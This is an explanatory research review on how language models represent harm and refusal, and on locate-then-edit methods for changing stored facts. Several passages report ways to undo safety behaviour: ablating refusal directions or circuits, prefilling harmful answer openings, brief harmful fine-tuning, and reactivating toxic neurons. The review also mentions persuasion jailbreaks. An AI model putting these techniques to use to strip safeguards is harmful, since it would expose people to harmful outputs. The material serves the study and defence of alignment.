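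Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse a harmless request, so refusals alone cannot show that the two directions represent different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore told the model that a user wanted to make a cake and asked whether this could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. The model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

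The first result is good causal evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgment, because a general push towards refusing would favour "No". The second result is weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves this judgment unchanged. The refusal direction also produced "No" when the user wanted to make a bomb, where the right answer was "Certainly". The direction may only promote words of refusal, which could hide a change in judgment. Replying to a similar question on a forum, Zhao and colleagues agreed that this is possible, and left open whether models represent the idea of declining to answer or only the words for it.

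Evidence independent of this test also supports the separation. When the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, their refusals changed but their internal harmfulness signal stayed largely the same. This signal can also reveal harmful requests that a model fails to refuse. In Qwen2, it identified 75 per cent of harmful prompts that had used persuasion to get an answer, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

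### The layers where recognition and refusal diverge

The two directions are more distinct in some layers than in others. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, *HARC* found that their cosine similarity peaked around layer 12 and fell between layers 20 and 28. Steering a model in the middle layers could therefore affect recognition and refusal together, even if the two are more separate in later layers. This may be one reason the yoga example is hard to interpret.

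*HARC* calculated both directions from the same harmful and harmless prompts, at the two token positions that Zhao and colleagues had used, so the difference between the directions could partly reflect token position. To address this, it calculated two more directions from the first 32 tokens of the model's answers. The harmfulness direction came from comparing harmful answers with benign ones, and the refusal direction came from comparing refusals with harmful answers.

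At layer 27, the two harmfulness directions were similar to each other, and so were the two refusal directions. Each harmfulness direction was almost perpendicular to each refusal direction. Position is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference between harmfulness and refusal directions. The same pattern appeared in five model families.

The directions from the answers also showed that a model sometimes failed to represent a request as harmful but represented its own answer as harmful while writing it. Harm recognition can therefore happen after the model has started to answer.

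### Comparing neurons, heads, layers and directions

*On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) scored attention heads by how much each one affects safety, and found that certain heads matter a lot for safety but little for helpfulness. Chen and colleagues, in contrast, found that the MLP neurons involved in safety and helpfulness overlap. Both findings can be true if a few heads carry information about harm to neurons that shape many kinds of response.

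How much a model's safety depends on a few attention heads also varies with how developers train it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) introduced a method that randomly switches off attention heads during training, a form of dropout, to spread safety over more of them. The paper reports that this made models more robust without reducing their general abilities.

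Searching for one type of unit at a time can miss how heads and neurons work together. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) used a learned mask to search for both in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They found a circuit with about 3 per cent of the heads and 0.8 per cent of the neurons that had a large effect on refusals and a much smaller one on other abilities. When they kept this circuit fixed while training the model to be more helpful, the model retained 96.5 per cent of its safety. As with masks for facts, other sets of components might work equally well.

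| Unit | How researchers choose it | Main complication |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | Activation changes most in safety training | Many also affect helpfulness |
| Attention heads | Intervening on the head affects safety most | Different training can spread the function |
| Heads and neurons together | Learned mask | Other sets might also work |
| Layers | Activations on harmful and harmless prompts start to differ | Li and colleagues could not reproduce the result |
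| Directions | Average activations on harmful and harmless prompts differ | Several directions can affect refusal |

These units could be parts of one mechanism seen at different levels, because heads and neurons write the vectors that make up the residual stream. If $\hat r$ is the refusal direction scaled to length one, and each $o_c$ is what one head or neuron has written at a position by layer $\ell$, then

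$$\hat r \cdot h_\ell = \hat r \cdot h_0 + \sum_c \hat r \cdot o_c$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's initial vector. Suppose one attention head contributes 2 to this sum when a request is harmful, one group of neurons adds 3 if that request is in English, and a different group adds 3 if it is in Bengali. The total is 5 in both languages, so the direction is the same even though most of the components differ. This could explain why safety neurons overlap little between some languages while *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) finds a shared direction.

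Good evidence supports at least two mechanisms, one for recognising harm and one for refusing, and refusal may itself involve several mechanisms. It is less clear which neurons and heads belong to each. Chen and colleagues chose neurons by comparing models before and after safety training, which could identify neurons for either recognition or refusal. Liang and colleagues compared harmful with harmless prompts, which also mixes recognition with refusal if the model refuses only the harmful prompts.

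### Controlling a refusal without knowing about harm

A component can be essential for refusing without containing any knowledge of harm. When Chen and colleagues checked which words the top safety neurons in Llama 2 promote, they found words related to food, conjunctions and closing brackets, but nothing related to safety. This result doesn't suggest that the neurons store facts about danger, though the method may miss what they do in combination.

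The features that Joad and colleagues found are stronger evidence for this objection. Some are active both when a model refuses to help with a crime and when it declines to answer an incomplete question. Since the incomplete question is harmless, these features more likely help the model decline requests in general than recognize harm.

The harmfulness direction is a better candidate for knowledge of harm, but it may summarise a judgment that draws on knowledge stored elsewhere. Recognising that mixing two cleaning products is dangerous, for example, requires knowledge of the gas they produce. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. The forum post *harmfulness directions in olmo* also found related but distinct directions for different kinds of harm in an OLMo model. It warns that such directions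 can score well by picking up particular words or sentence structures, so researchers need to test them on prompts of a different kind. A direction that responds to the word "bomb" might miss the danger of mixing cleaning products and wrongly flag a question about bath bombs.

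## When refusal forms during training

Post-training could teach a model to refuse by building a new mechanism, or by strengthening and connecting abilities it learned in pre-training. Post-training hardly changes how models retrieve well-known facts, but it seems to change refusal more.

### Base models that already refuse

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They formatted each request as a chat, so that the model would continue with an assistant's answer, and counted as refusals the answers that opened with phrases such as "I cannot". On average, the base models refused 48 per cent of the requests and the chat versions refused 90 per cent. Both refused only 3 per cent of harmless requests, so the base models were responding to something about the harmful ones.

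The researchers then calculated a refusal direction for each chat model, as in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, and applied it to the corresponding base model. In Qwen and Gemma, adding the direction made the base model refuse more often, and removing it almost eliminated refusals. For these two models, chat training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that already existed.

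However, both models came out after ChatGPT, so their pre-training text may have included chatbot refusals. Commenters on the post added that the pre-training data for the next Qwen generation deliberately included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models.

LLaMA 1 was trained on web text that predates ChatGPT, yet its base model still refused about half of the harmful requests. These refusals were short and blunt, and removing the refusal direction did not stop them. Its chat version, Vicuna, stopped refusing when its own refusal direction was removed, but not when the base model's direction was removed. Chat training therefore seems to have changed the refusal mechanism more in this model, although the comparison is less reliable because LLaMA 1 also gave poor answers in general.

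Refusal also depends on the prompt. According to a reply under the post, Pythia 12B refused 13 per cent of harmful requests with a plain prompt, but all of them when the prompt first described a helpful and polite assistant. In many of these refusals, the model said that it did not understand or could not help. Assistants in ordinary text sometimes refuse harmful instructions, and a base model may imitate them. One commenter suggested that a base model would portray a "henchman" as having fewer scruples.

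### The first words of an answer

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) showed that a base model needs little to appear safe. They gave two base models 330 harmful instructions, along with the first words of each answer. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers.

| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
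| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The base models could therefore already continue a refusal, and post-training could make them much safer just by making such an opening more likely. To see whether it does this, Qi and colleagues compared the aligned and base models' predictions at each position $t$ of a harmful answer $y$ to a request $x$:

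$$D_t = \sum_w p_{\text{aligned}}(w \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\log \frac{p_{\text{aligned}}(w \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The sum covers every token $w$ in the vocabulary, and $D_t$ is zero when the two models make the same prediction. $D_t$ was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. When the researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the aligned models gave harmful answers over 50 per cent of the time, up from almost zero.

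"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" describes alignment as shallow when it mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. The term does not refer to layers of the network. Shallow alignment was easy to undo. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers in Llama 2 7B Chat from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent. Training a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals made its alignment more robust. The models tested are now old, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

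### Refusal circuits in base models

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, searched for the parts of a base model that produce its refusals. They used a learned mask to select rows of the MLP weight matrices, leaving attention untouched, and trained it to reduce

$$\mathcal L = \alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{refuse}}(\text{circuit}) + \beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{comply}}(\text{rest}) + \lambda\,\text{size}$$

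The first term is small if the model refuses with only the selected MLP rows on. The second is small if the model gives harmful answers with those rows off, and the third keeps the selection small. The search used 100 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The resulting circuits contained less than 1 per cent of the model's parameters.

The intact Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B models refused 48, 35 and 16 per cent of harmful requests from a different data set. All three refused every request with only the circuit on and none with only the circuit off. In a larger test on 159 requests, Yu and colleagues also switched off an equal number of randomly chosen rows. The table shows the percentage of requests refused.

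| Model | Intact | Circuit off | Random rows off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 55.3 | 0.0 | 37.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61.0 | 0.6 | 22.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.8 | 0.6 | 42.1 |

This is good causal evidence that refusal in these models depends on a small set of MLP rows. But in Qwen, switching off random rows increased harmful answers by more than half as much as switching off that set, so refusal there is fragile in general. The Mistral model is instruction-tuned, according to the paper's appendix, so it provides little evidence about base models. The direct evidence comes from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, which both came out after ChatGPT.

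Yu and colleagues did not test the isolated circuit on harmless requests, so a circuit that answered every request with "I cannot" would also have scored 100 per cent. The circuit can produce refusals, but it may be unable to detect which requests call for one.

### How the circuits change in alignment

Yu and colleagues then used SFT to train the Llama 3 base model to refuse, and repeated the search at 20 checkpoints, starting each search from the previous circuit. Circuits at neighbouring checkpoints overlapped by 98 per cent early in training and by 78 per cent at the end. The base model's circuit overlapped with the later ones by about 60 per cent.

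The researchers conclude that the circuits gradually change. However, independent searches at a single checkpoint produced circuits with an overlap of only 26 per cent (rows in both circuits divided by rows in either). Two circuits of 10,000 rows each would therefore share about 4,100. This is far more than chance would produce, but it means that many different selections of rows can pass the same test. Some of the apparent change during training could therefore come from the search moving between equally good circuits. Repeating the search 20 times on an unchanged model, starting each time from the last result, would measure this effect.

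A training experiment gives better evidence that the base model's circuit is useful for alignment. Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3 to refuse while updating only certain weights.

| Weights that could change | Harmful answers to harmful requests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 50.3% | 0.8% |
| All layers | 17.0% | 18.8% |
| Random MLP rows | 18.9% | 2.8% |
| Circuit | 5.7% | 1.6% |

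Over four runs, training the circuit again made the model safer than training random rows, with harmful answers averaging 5.5 per cent compared with 20.3 per cent. This supports the idea that post-training can build on an existing mechanism. But training random rows also made the model much safer, so alignment does not need this circuit. In Qwen, with DPO instead of SFT, training random rows worked as well as training the circuit and caused fewer unnecessary refusals.

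On harmful requests worded to resemble harmless ones, Llama 3 still gave harmful answers 62 per cent of the time after training only the circuit, compared with 50.5 per cent after training all layers. The circuit-trained model's willingness to answer harmless requests may partly reflect less sensitivity to this kind of harm.

### Refusal directions before and after post-training

Du and colleagues tested whether the base model's refusal direction still works after post-training. They again used the base, SFT and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They removed each direction while the model processed 100 harmful requests, and added it while the model processed 100 harmless ones. The table shows the percentage of requests refused.

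| Direction | SFT model, harmful, removed | SFT model, harmless, added | Instruct model, harmful, removed | Instruct model, harmless, added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99 | 1 | 98 | 0 |
| From the base model | 99 | 85 | 95 | 8 |
| From the SFT model | 79 | 100 | 36 | 98 |
| From the instruct model | Not tested | Not tested | 1 | 100 |

The base direction barely affected the instruct model and had a very low cosine similarity with the directions from both post-trained models. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. But adding the base direction made the SFT model refuse most harmless requests, although removing it did not reduce the model's refusals at all. The SFT model could therefore still respond to the base direction without needing it to refuse.

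The similarity may also be low partly because the two directions capture different things. The base model refused only 21 per cent of the harmful requests, so the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests may mostly reflect harmfulness. The instruct model refused nearly all of them, so the same calculation also captures refusal, which Zhao and colleagues found to be separate from recognising harm. Du and colleagues also added each direction at its original length, so a larger multiple of the base direction might have had more effect on the instruct model.

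Du and colleagues also found limited transfer in Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the models in which Kissane and colleagues found a shared mechanism. The two results are compatible because Kissane and colleagues moved directions from chat models to base models, while Du and colleagues moved them from base models to chat models. Both models may use the same direction, but it may be easier to estimate from the chat model's many refusals than from the base model's few.

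Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, compared five released versions of OLMo-2 1B, from the base model to the final instruct model. He calculated a refusal direction for each version and removed it while the model responded to 60 harmful requests. The base model rarely refused, and removing its direction had almost no effect. Before removal, all the later versions refused nearly every request. Removing the direction reduced refusals somewhat after SFT, and much more after DPO and reinforcement learning.

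A working refusal direction was therefore present by the end of SFT, and it was nearly the same as the final one. The Llama results in the table are similar in one respect, because removing the SFT model's own direction reduced its refusals only from 99 to 79 per cent. Later training may make refusal depend more on a single direction. However, the released OLMo versions differ in training data and objectives, and Labunets notes that the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one stage.

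### How DPO reduces toxic text

Earlier research on offensive language also found that post-training changed a model's behaviour without erasing the mechanism behind it. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe on GPT-2 Medium to detect toxic text. They then selected the 128 MLP neurons whose output vectors were most similar to the probe's direction. Many of these neurons promoted swear words or insults.

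Training with DPO on about 24,600 pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts cut the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, but hardly changed these vectors. Every weight vector had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. The toxic neurons fired less because many small changes elsewhere had shifted the residual stream away from the patterns that activate them. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses the model's ability to write toxic text without removing it. They could restore the toxic behaviour by reactivating the neurons.

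Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that this explanation was incomplete. In GPT-2 Medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. If $T$ is the toxicity score, these neurons account for the following share of DPO's effect:

$$\text{share} = \frac{T_{\text{before}} - T_{\text{patched}}}{T_{\text{before}} - T_{\text{DPO}}}$$

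The share was $(0.545 - 0.465)/(0.545 - 0.210)$, or 24 per cent, in GPT-2 Medium and 2.5 per cent in Gemma. To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues calculated each neuron's contribution to toxicity as $m_i\,(v_i \cdot \hat w)$, where $m_i$ is the neuron's activation, $v_i$ is the vector it writes and $\hat w$ is the probe's direction. They found four groups of neurons whose contribution fell. The groups are illustrated here with invented numbers.

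| $v_i \cdot \hat w$ | Activation before DPO | Activation after DPO | Change in contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| −1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| −1 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.1 |

Lee and colleagues had considered only the kind of neuron in the first row. Patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 Medium and Mistral, and slightly less in the other two models. But together the groups contain every neuron whose contribution fell, which is 52 to 58 per cent of all MLP neurons, so the result shows that DPO's effect is widely distributed, not that four small groups control toxicity. The test also leaves out the neurons whose contribution rose.

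The correction concerns how DPO avoids toxic text and does not affect the finding that the toxic vectors remain after DPO. These experiments measured how models continue offensive prompts, so they do not show that refusal works the same way.

### How the end of pre-training affects refusal

The text used late in pre-training can affect refusal even when tests after SFT show no difference. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of an OLMo-2 1B checkpoint taken after 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens of one kind of text: general web pages, filtered web pages, discussions of values and AI behaviour, safety text, mathematics or synthetic educational text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions.

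All six copies then went through the same SFT, which included examples of refusals, and the same DPO, which rewarded helpful answers. After SFT, the copies scored within about a point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability. The researchers then measured how much refusal each copy lost in DPO:

$$E = R_{\text{SFT}} - R_{\text{DPO}}$$

Here $R$ is the percentage of harmful requests that the model refuses. The web-text copy started at 89.5 per cent and lost 32.2 points, while the safety-text copy started at 88.2 per cent and lost 24.0. A copy that went straight from the checkpoint to SFT lost 37.8 points.

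Exposure to refusal phrases does not seem to explain the difference. The text about values contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text but gave no consistent protection. Filtered web text and mathematics did not help either, but educational text helped on some tests.

The safety text also worked better when it came last. When Lu and colleagues trained one copy on filtered web text and then safety text, it lost 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 points on three sets of harmful requests. When the order was reversed, the losses were 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points.

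The pattern was similar with reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task. Both copies learned the task equally well, but the web-text copy lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety-text copy lost 6.1. In Pythia-1B, DPO reduced refusal by 25.3 points in the web-text copy and 10.5 in the safety-text copy. The effect therefore occurs in more than one model and with more than one kind of post-training, but both models are small.

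The same 500 million tokens helped less when the researchers added them later in pre-training. The benefit fell from 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens to 3.0 after 504 billion, where results varied a lot between runs, and to about 0.5 after 4 trillion. The effect could still matter in practice if it depends on the tokens' share of training rather than their number. The 500 million tokens were about 1 per cent of the earlier training in the main experiment, and Olmo 3's midtraining stage is about 1.7 per cent of its pre-training.

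The safety text did not make the model better at judging harm. The safety-text copy of OLMo-2 also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were. Lu and colleagues looked for an internal cause but did not find one. DPO changed the weights of both copies by almost the same amount, and projecting activations onto a refusal direction did not clearly separate them.

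### Building refusal or strengthening it

The choice between the two explanations depends partly on what counts as refusal. Qi and colleagues supplied only the first few words of a refusal and showed that the ability to write one comes from pre-training. Base models differ most in whether a harmful request is enough to trigger those first words.

The base versions of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 often already link harm to refusal, and the chat model's refusal direction can control their responses. Chat training strengthened this link. In OLMo-2 1B, the base model rarely refuses and has no working refusal direction, so supervised fine-tuning seems to have built most of the link. LLaMA 1 falls in between, because its base model refuses often but apparently through a different mechanism from its chat version. Chatbot text in pre-training may explain part of this variation, but the models also differ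 in size and ability, and the researchers used different prompts.

An aligned model may no longer use a refusal circuit found in its base model. A direct test would switch off that circuit at each later checkpoint. If refusals disappeared every time, post-training would have strengthened the old circuit. If refusals survived, post-training would have built another circuit, even if the two shared many rows.

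## Editing facts by changing located weights

If researchers know which weights store a fact, they should be able to correct it by changing only those weights. Locate-then-edit methods try to do this by using causal tracing to choose one or more MLP layers, then calculating a change to one weight matrix in each. Ordinary fine-tuning instead determines the weight changes through training.

### Writing one fact with ROME

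Meng and colleagues introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) together with causal tracing. ROME changes the second of an MLP layer's two weight matrices, $W$, which maps the neurons' activations to the layer's output. It treats the vector of all the activations as one key, $k$, and the output as its value, $v$, so that $v = Wk$. This differs from the account in which each neuron has its own key and value.

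To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. It runs the model on "Space Needle" after 50 short random passages and averages the activations at the name's last token. The average is the key, $k_*$.
2. It searches for an output vector, $v_*$, that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. The search also tries to preserve how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
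3. It changes $W$ so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$.

Many matrices would satisfy the last step, and ROME chooses the one that disturbs existing pairs least. If the columns of $K$ and $V$ are the layer's existing keys and values, the new matrix $\hat W$ solves

$$\min_{\hat W} \lVert \hat W K - V \rVert^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

Meng and colleagues assume that pre-training has already made $W$ the best fit to the existing pairs, which means that $WKK^\top = VK^\top$. The new constraint adds a term with an unknown vector $\Lambda$, giving $\hat W KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$. Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing $C$ for $KK^\top$, gives

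$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Substituting $\hat W$ into $\hat W k_* = v_*$ gives the formula for $\Lambda$. The change to $W$ is a rank-one matrix, meaning a column multiplied by a row. Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from Wikipedia text because they cannot list every key the model uses.

In an invented example, $W$ is the two-by-two identity matrix and the existing keys are $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The key for the Space Needle is $(2, 1)$, so the layer's output is also $(2, 1)$. The first entry favours "Seattle" and the second favours "Paris". The desired output is $(0, 3)$.

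$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1}k_* = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 0-2 \\ 3-1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 & -1 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -1 \\ 0.5 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $(2, 1)$ gives $(0, 3)$, as intended. But the output for the key $(2, 0)$ changes from $(2, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, and the output for $(0, 1)$ changes to $(-1, 2)$. The total squared error on the old pairs is 4, the lowest possible for this edit. ROME limits the damage to other knowledge but cannot prevent it when keys overlap. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so more keys can fit with little overlap.

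### Writing thousands of facts with MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME inserts one fact at a time. MEMIT, the method in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts a whole batch. If $K_1$ contains the new keys, $V_1$ the desired outputs, and $R = V_1 - WK_1$ the difference from the current outputs, the change to one layer is

$$\Delta_{\text{MEMIT}} = R K_1^\top \left(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top\right)^{-1}$$

Here $C_0$ is an estimate of $KK^\top$, multiplied by a number that sets how strongly the edit protects old pairs. MEMIT balances errors on new and old pairs, whereas ROME fits the new pair exactly.

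MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first calculates what each subject's residual stream should be after layer 8. It then changes layer 3 to supply a sixth of the difference, runs the model again, changes layer 4 to supply a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. If every step works perfectly, each layer adds an equal share.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, restrict which changes are allowed. They collect keys $K_0$ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and calculate a matrix $P$ for which $PK_0 = 0$. Any change of the form $\Delta P$ then leaves the outputs for those keys as they were:

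$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

If $K_p$ contains the keys from earlier edits, the full update is

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = R K_1^\top P \left(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I\right)^{-1}$$

Suppose that in the two-by-two example the only protected key is $(2, 0)$. AlphaEdit can then change only the second column of $W$. Leaving out the term $I$, which keeps changes small, the result is

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

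The Space Needle again gives $(0, 3)$, and the output for $(2, 0)$ does not change. But the unprotected key $(0, 1)$ now gives $(-2, 3)$, twice as far from its original output as after the ROME edit. The guarantee covers only knowledge that the sampled keys represent. It is also only approximate for real keys, because they have at least a small component in nearly every direction, and Fang and colleagues treat the least-used directions as unused.

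### Testing an edit

Researchers usually ask four things about an edit:

- *Efficacy:* does the edited prompt now produce the new answer?
- *Paraphrase:* do reworded prompts produce it too?
- *Locality:* do facts that should stay the same, such as the locations of other Seattle landmarks, stay the same?
- *Ripple effects:* do facts that follow from the new one change as well?

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a data set of about 22,000 false facts to insert. An edit counts as effective if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. It counts as local if the old answer remains more probable than the new one for similar subjects. The table shows results in per cent.

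| Model | Edits | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | One, by fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | One, by ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J | 10,000, by ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| GPT-J | 10,000, by MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2,000, by MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2,000, by AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

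ROME's single edits were precise by these measures. After one edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL described him as the inventor of the first vaccine but still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy and astrophysics. After 10,000 ROME edits, GPT-J scored about 50 per cent on every measure, as a model with random preferences would. MEMIT made 10,000 edits to GPT-J in a single batch with much less damage, but performed poorly on Llama 3 when it made 2,000 edits in successive batches.

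AlphaEdit worked much better in that setting, although Llama 3's locality still fell from 89.5 to 67.9 per cent. The locality prompts are about subjects similar to the edited ones, and the keys for these similar subjects are probably among the hardest to protect.

A high efficacy score doesn't guarantee that the model will give the new answer. If an edit raises the probability of "Paris" (the new answer) to 3 per cent and lowers that of "Seattle" (the old one) to 2 per cent, it counts as a success even if some other word has a probability of 40 per cent.

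### Related facts that fail to change

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested whether editing one fact also changes the facts that follow from it. For example, if an edit makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of the musician Prince, then Prince should also become a sibling of Carminowe. The paper counted only edits that had worked and related questions that the model could answer beforehand. The table shows ROME's average accuracy in GPT-2 XL for each kind of question, illustrated with the Prince edit.

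| What the test covers | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Carminowe's sibling is Prince | 26.5% |
| Facts about the new answer | The profession of Prince's sibling | 37.9% |
| Facts that lead to the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 37.7% |
| Unrelated facts about the subject | Prince's mother, who stays the same | 37.6% |

MEMIT had similar scores. Edits did carry over to other names for the subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson", with at least 87 per cent accuracy in every setting. Average accuracy on all tests ranged from 38 to 66 per cent across the models and weight-editing methods. Larger models did better. Accuracy on logical consequences was lower for popular subjects. With ROME in GPT-J, it was 5.5 per cent for popular subjects and 53.8 per cent for randomly chosen ones. *ChainEdit* (2025) still describes logical consequences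 as the most challenging category of ripple effect.

The last row of the table shows that ROME often damages other facts about the same subject. A likely reason is that the key depends on the subject's name and not on the question that follows it, so the edited layer writes the same new vector whether the prompt is about Prince's siblings or his mother.

The other failures have several possible causes. ROME's edits work in only one direction, as the earlier example of Canada's capital showed. Some components may also serve only one question format, as Elhelo and colleagues found, so an edit made with one format may miss them. The models' reasoning ability explains only part of the problem, because they could work out many of the consequences when the new fact was in the prompt. When Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine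 that", accuracy was 29 percentage points higher than with ROME in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and more than 10 points higher in GPT-NeoX.

Edits to common sense, covered earlier, also had little effect on related judgments.

### Realistic questions

The reported success of editing comes partly from lenient tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited models to correct wrong answers to ordinary trivia questions, such as whom the photographer Grete Stern married (Horacio Coppola).

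The usual test of an edit often relies on teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct answer word by word as it responds. If the correct answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model would have begun with "Carlos", the test records an error but still supplies "Horacio" before the model predicts the next word. The model can then get half the marks by predicting "Coppola". *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes the same procedure, in which later words do not depend on what the model wrote earlier. The test also stops the answer at the correct length, so it misses any mistakes that would follow.

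Yang and colleagues instead let the model write freely until it stopped and had another language model judge the answer. The table shows the percentage of single edits that succeeded in Llama 3 8B.

| Method | Usual test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 56.0 |
| ROME | 98.7 | 69.1 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 64.9 |

In Llama-2-7b-chat, six editing methods averaged 38.5 per cent on the realistic test. The average was low largely because two methods that store edits in added modules scored 1.2 and 21.6 per cent. With these methods, the scores were low mainly because the models often gave the right answer and then continued with wrong information. ROME scored 58.5 per cent, slightly less than the fine-tuning method at 61.1. Locate-then-edit methods therefore have some success on realistic questions, but no consistent advantage over fine-tuning for single edits.

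Some successful edits may not involve learning the fact. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) added tests with negation and fact-checking, and concluded that even the best methods often rely on shortcuts. For example, an edited model that completes both "The Space Needle is in" and "The Space Needle is not in" with "Paris" has linked a name to a word without representing the new location.

### Damage from many edits

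A single edit can occasionally ruin a model. Benz and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL place China in Antarctica, and the model's perplexity rose about fiftyfold. Similar edits about Sri Lanka and Germany did not cause this damage. Earlier work had found that ROME can fail this way when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. In that case, the denominator in the formula for $\Lambda$ is abnormal, and the change to the weights becomes enormous.

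More often, the damage accumulates. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that repeatedly editing GPT-J with either ROME or MEMIT gradually affected other facts and then broke the model. The gradual phase lasted much longer with MEMIT. On Yang and colleagues' realistic test, the average success rate fell to about 10 per cent after 1,000 consecutive edits.

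AlphaEdit delays this damage. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced AlphaEdit's main scores after 2,000 edits in Llama 3 8B, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, then continued to 10,000 edits. The table shows efficacy on CounterFact as a percentage.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
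| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

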